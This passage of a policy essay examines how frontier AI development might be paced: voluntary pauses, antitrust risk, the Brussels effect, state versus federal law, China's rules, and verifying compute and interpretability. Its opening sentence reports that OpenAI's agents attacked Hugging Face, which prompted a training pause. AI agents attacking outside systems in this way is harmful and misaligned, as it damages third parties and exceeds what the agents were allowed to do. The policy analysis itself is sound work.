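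That summer some developers paused anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning training and slowed other work, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned run to 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. So a company will stop for a while without a law, at least after a frightening public failure. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause evidently did it little harm.

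On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to learn much from.

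Critics questioned Dario Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the familiar complaint that heavy rules protect established companies. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller firms, but a start-up nearing the frontier would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

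On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but a major index was adding the stock at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that investors like delay.

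Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the pause, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

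### The antitrust problem

Developers could try to solve the problem in the payoff table by agreeing to go slower, but American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as such a restriction. A 1980s statute that covers joint research would only partly protect them.

Officials are wary of granting an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

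Kanter is right about much of what developers might share. Since 2014 the agencies have said that companies can usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks, and a warning that a certain input makes models misbehave is similar. Interpretability tools would probably fall into the same category. An agreement on release dates is much closer to what cartels do. Mondaq notes that each company may slow its own work, but that slowing down together raises greater concern.

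The uncertainty is worse because the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) reported that the agencies had asked for comments on a replacement but hadn't issued one. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of agreeing to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*…).

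If Congress orders every frontier developer to examine its models before release, each company can comply without reaching an agreement with its rivals. A mandate therefore avoids most of the difficulties of coordinating a voluntary pause, whether or not interpretability works.

### When a market can export its rule

A law passed in one country can change how companies behave in others. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It happens when a market is too valuable to leave and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making two.

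Suppose the EU provides a fifth of Heron's revenue, or $200 million a year. If an inspection rule costs $50 million a year, Heron's maker will stay in the EU. Because it sells the same model everywhere, customers in Brazil and Japan will also get an inspected model. But suppose the rule requires a more interpretable and weaker design. If the weaker model loses the company 30% of its $800 million in sales elsewhere, selling it everywhere would cost $240 million, more than the company earns in the EU. Training a separate European model would probably cost even more. The company would leave the EU or offer customers there an old model that the rule doesn't cover.

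A rule spreads if it is cheap to comply with and drives companies out if it is expensive. Market size also matters, so developers would have much less reason to seek a British certificate than a European one.

Legislators also copy each other. Utah's HB 286 had the same computing and $500 million revenue thresholds as California's law. This helps companies as long as the states' requirements match. If California required blind audits and New York required readable reasoning, a developer would have to meet both requirements, and might prefer to fight them.

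The EU has partly retreated from its own rules. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. A year later the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that the EU did not change its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Those rules have required adversarial testing and incident reports since August 2025, and no major American developer has left Europe because of them. But they are fairly easy to follow, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a requirement to understand their models.

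### Washington against the states

If a US state mandated interpretability, an obvious response for companies that opposed the rule would be to ask Congress to override it, which is called preemption. Attempts at preemption since 2025 suggest how such an effort might unfold.

The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286, a state AI bill, was "unfixable", and the bill died there after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 would have required little more of developers than publishing safety plans and reporting incidents,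 so a state that required them to prove they understand their models could expect at least as much resistance.

A bipartisan House draft in June then offered federal rules in exchange for blocking state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, also objected to it at a debate on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, replied that conflicting rules could drive some services out of states with strict rules.

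By December, the trend was towards a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws stand. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act takes that approach, and Amodei supports it. But a floor leaves open who decides whether a state law is stricter. If a state accepted interpretability evidence in place of the federal audit, Heron's maker could argue that the state law was weaker, while the state could argue that it was stricter.

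The White House accord of September 2026 is another way to head off legislation, because companies that sign can say they already accept outside scrutiny. But the accord has no penalties, so F is zero in the compliance condition. The accord can work only through reputation or the threat of a law if companies ignore it.

### China's rules and the talks with Washington

American opponents of a slowdown usually point to China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump's answer to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese developers do face rules, contrary to what this remark implies.

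Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to write at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Unlike the United States, China already has something like a licence for release.

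China's tests of AI models mostly concern what a model says, including about politics. Chinese rules from 2022 encourage companies to make recommendation algorithms explainable and require them to tell users the basic principles of how the algorithms work. A voluntary safety framework from 2024 lists poor explainability as a risk. None of this requires anyone to understand a model's internals, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover models that aren't offered to the Chinese public.

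Chinese companies respond to these rules much as Western ones do. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to switch off customised humanlike agents before new rules on such services took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

Beijing might not welcome an American proposal to jointly slow AI development. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei gave some grounds for suspicion, since he wants to keep export controls on chips while the two countries cooperate. Even so, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further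 talks, which is useful but doesn't limit what either side builds.

*The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, describes how Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. He considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, shared testing before release harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. An agreement requiring both sides to understand their models isn't on his list, but it would probably be among the harder agreements to reach.

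### What inspectors could check

Countries can check each other's computing power because it depends on physical hardware. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days, assuming each chip averages about 400 trillion useful operations a second. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can detect a data center that size and the heat it gives off, and only a few companies can make the chips.

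Inspectors could also check a random sample of a country's chips to see whether it had declared all its large training runs. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training, which inspectors could examine later. If a secret run used 1% of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from that run.

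Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply China with restricted chips. A fixed limit would also permit increasingly capable models as algorithms improved.

Checking that a rival understands its model is much harder. An American inspector in Beijing would need access to the weights, which the developer would regard as a commercial and perhaps a military secret. She would also need to confirm that the model she inspects is the one in use and that no other exists. A fingerprint of the weights could help confirm the match, but examining one model cannot reveal a second one elsewhere. Even if she found no problems, a clean audit would provide only weak evidence.

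An international agreement requiring AI models to be interpretable would be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to count warheads and launchers, and they didn't need to know how a warhead worked. A limit on computing power would also require only counting. Verifying interpretability would be more like asking each side to prove that its warheads could never go off by accident, without showing anyone the design.

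Two rival states could limit computing power, which they can check, and raise the limit for both sides when scientists from each agree that interpretability methods have passed a public test. The test could, for example, require finding faults planted in models that neither government considers sensitive, so neither would have to hand over a secret model.

### Who gains if one country acts alone

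Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions let us calculate the effect of a law that binds only one team, a case they didn't consider. The result differs from what the usual objection to a national mandate predicts, which is that the mandate gives the lead to less careful developers.

When two teams have e and μ both at 1 and neither knows its capability, each takes half of full precautions without a law, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a law holds one team to complete safety, the other does best by taking about 82% of full precautions, because it no longer has to skimp to keep up. The unregulated team wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. Even the regulated team does better, succeeding 33% of the time instead of 25%.

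That depends on the free team caring about disaster and adjusting to its rival. Suppose instead that the home team already has a safety level of 0.8, and a foreign team stays at 0.3 whatever happens. Forcing the home team up to 1 raises the foreign team's chance of winning from about 88% to 96% and the chance of disaster from 64% to 67%. So the objection is right when the rival is reckless and won't adjust. People on both sides tend to have little evidence for their claims about whether Chinese developers fit that description.

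Amodei estimates that America's lead over China in AI is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An inspection rule that delayed developers by a month or so would use up only a small part of that lead, while a rule that required a different design and set them back a year or more could eliminate it. Any country acting alone therefore has a strong reason to require inspection and leave the design to the developer.

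A market-access rule would remove most of the commercial disadvantage, because it applies to everyone who sells in the country, but it would do little about military competition. If Americans could buy only examined models, a Chinese developer would have to submit its model for examination or give up its American customers. Heron's maker would then compete on equal terms at home, though abroad it would still face rivals whose models hadn't been examined. The rule also wouldn't cover models that a foreign army or laboratory kept for its own use.

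A shared pause would remove the disadvantage if everyone kept to it. Legislators could write one in advance, to take effect once enough other countries had passed the same rule. An earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind applied only if every rival joined, and Tech Trenches mocked it as one that "never has to be kept". A lower threshold would make the pause more likely to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force when 55 countries had ratified it, including rich ones responsible for 55% of the rich countries' emissions. For frontier AI, two countries might be enough. But Kyoto took almost seven years to reach its threshold, and if an AI agreement took that long, the models it was meant to cover would be obsolete.
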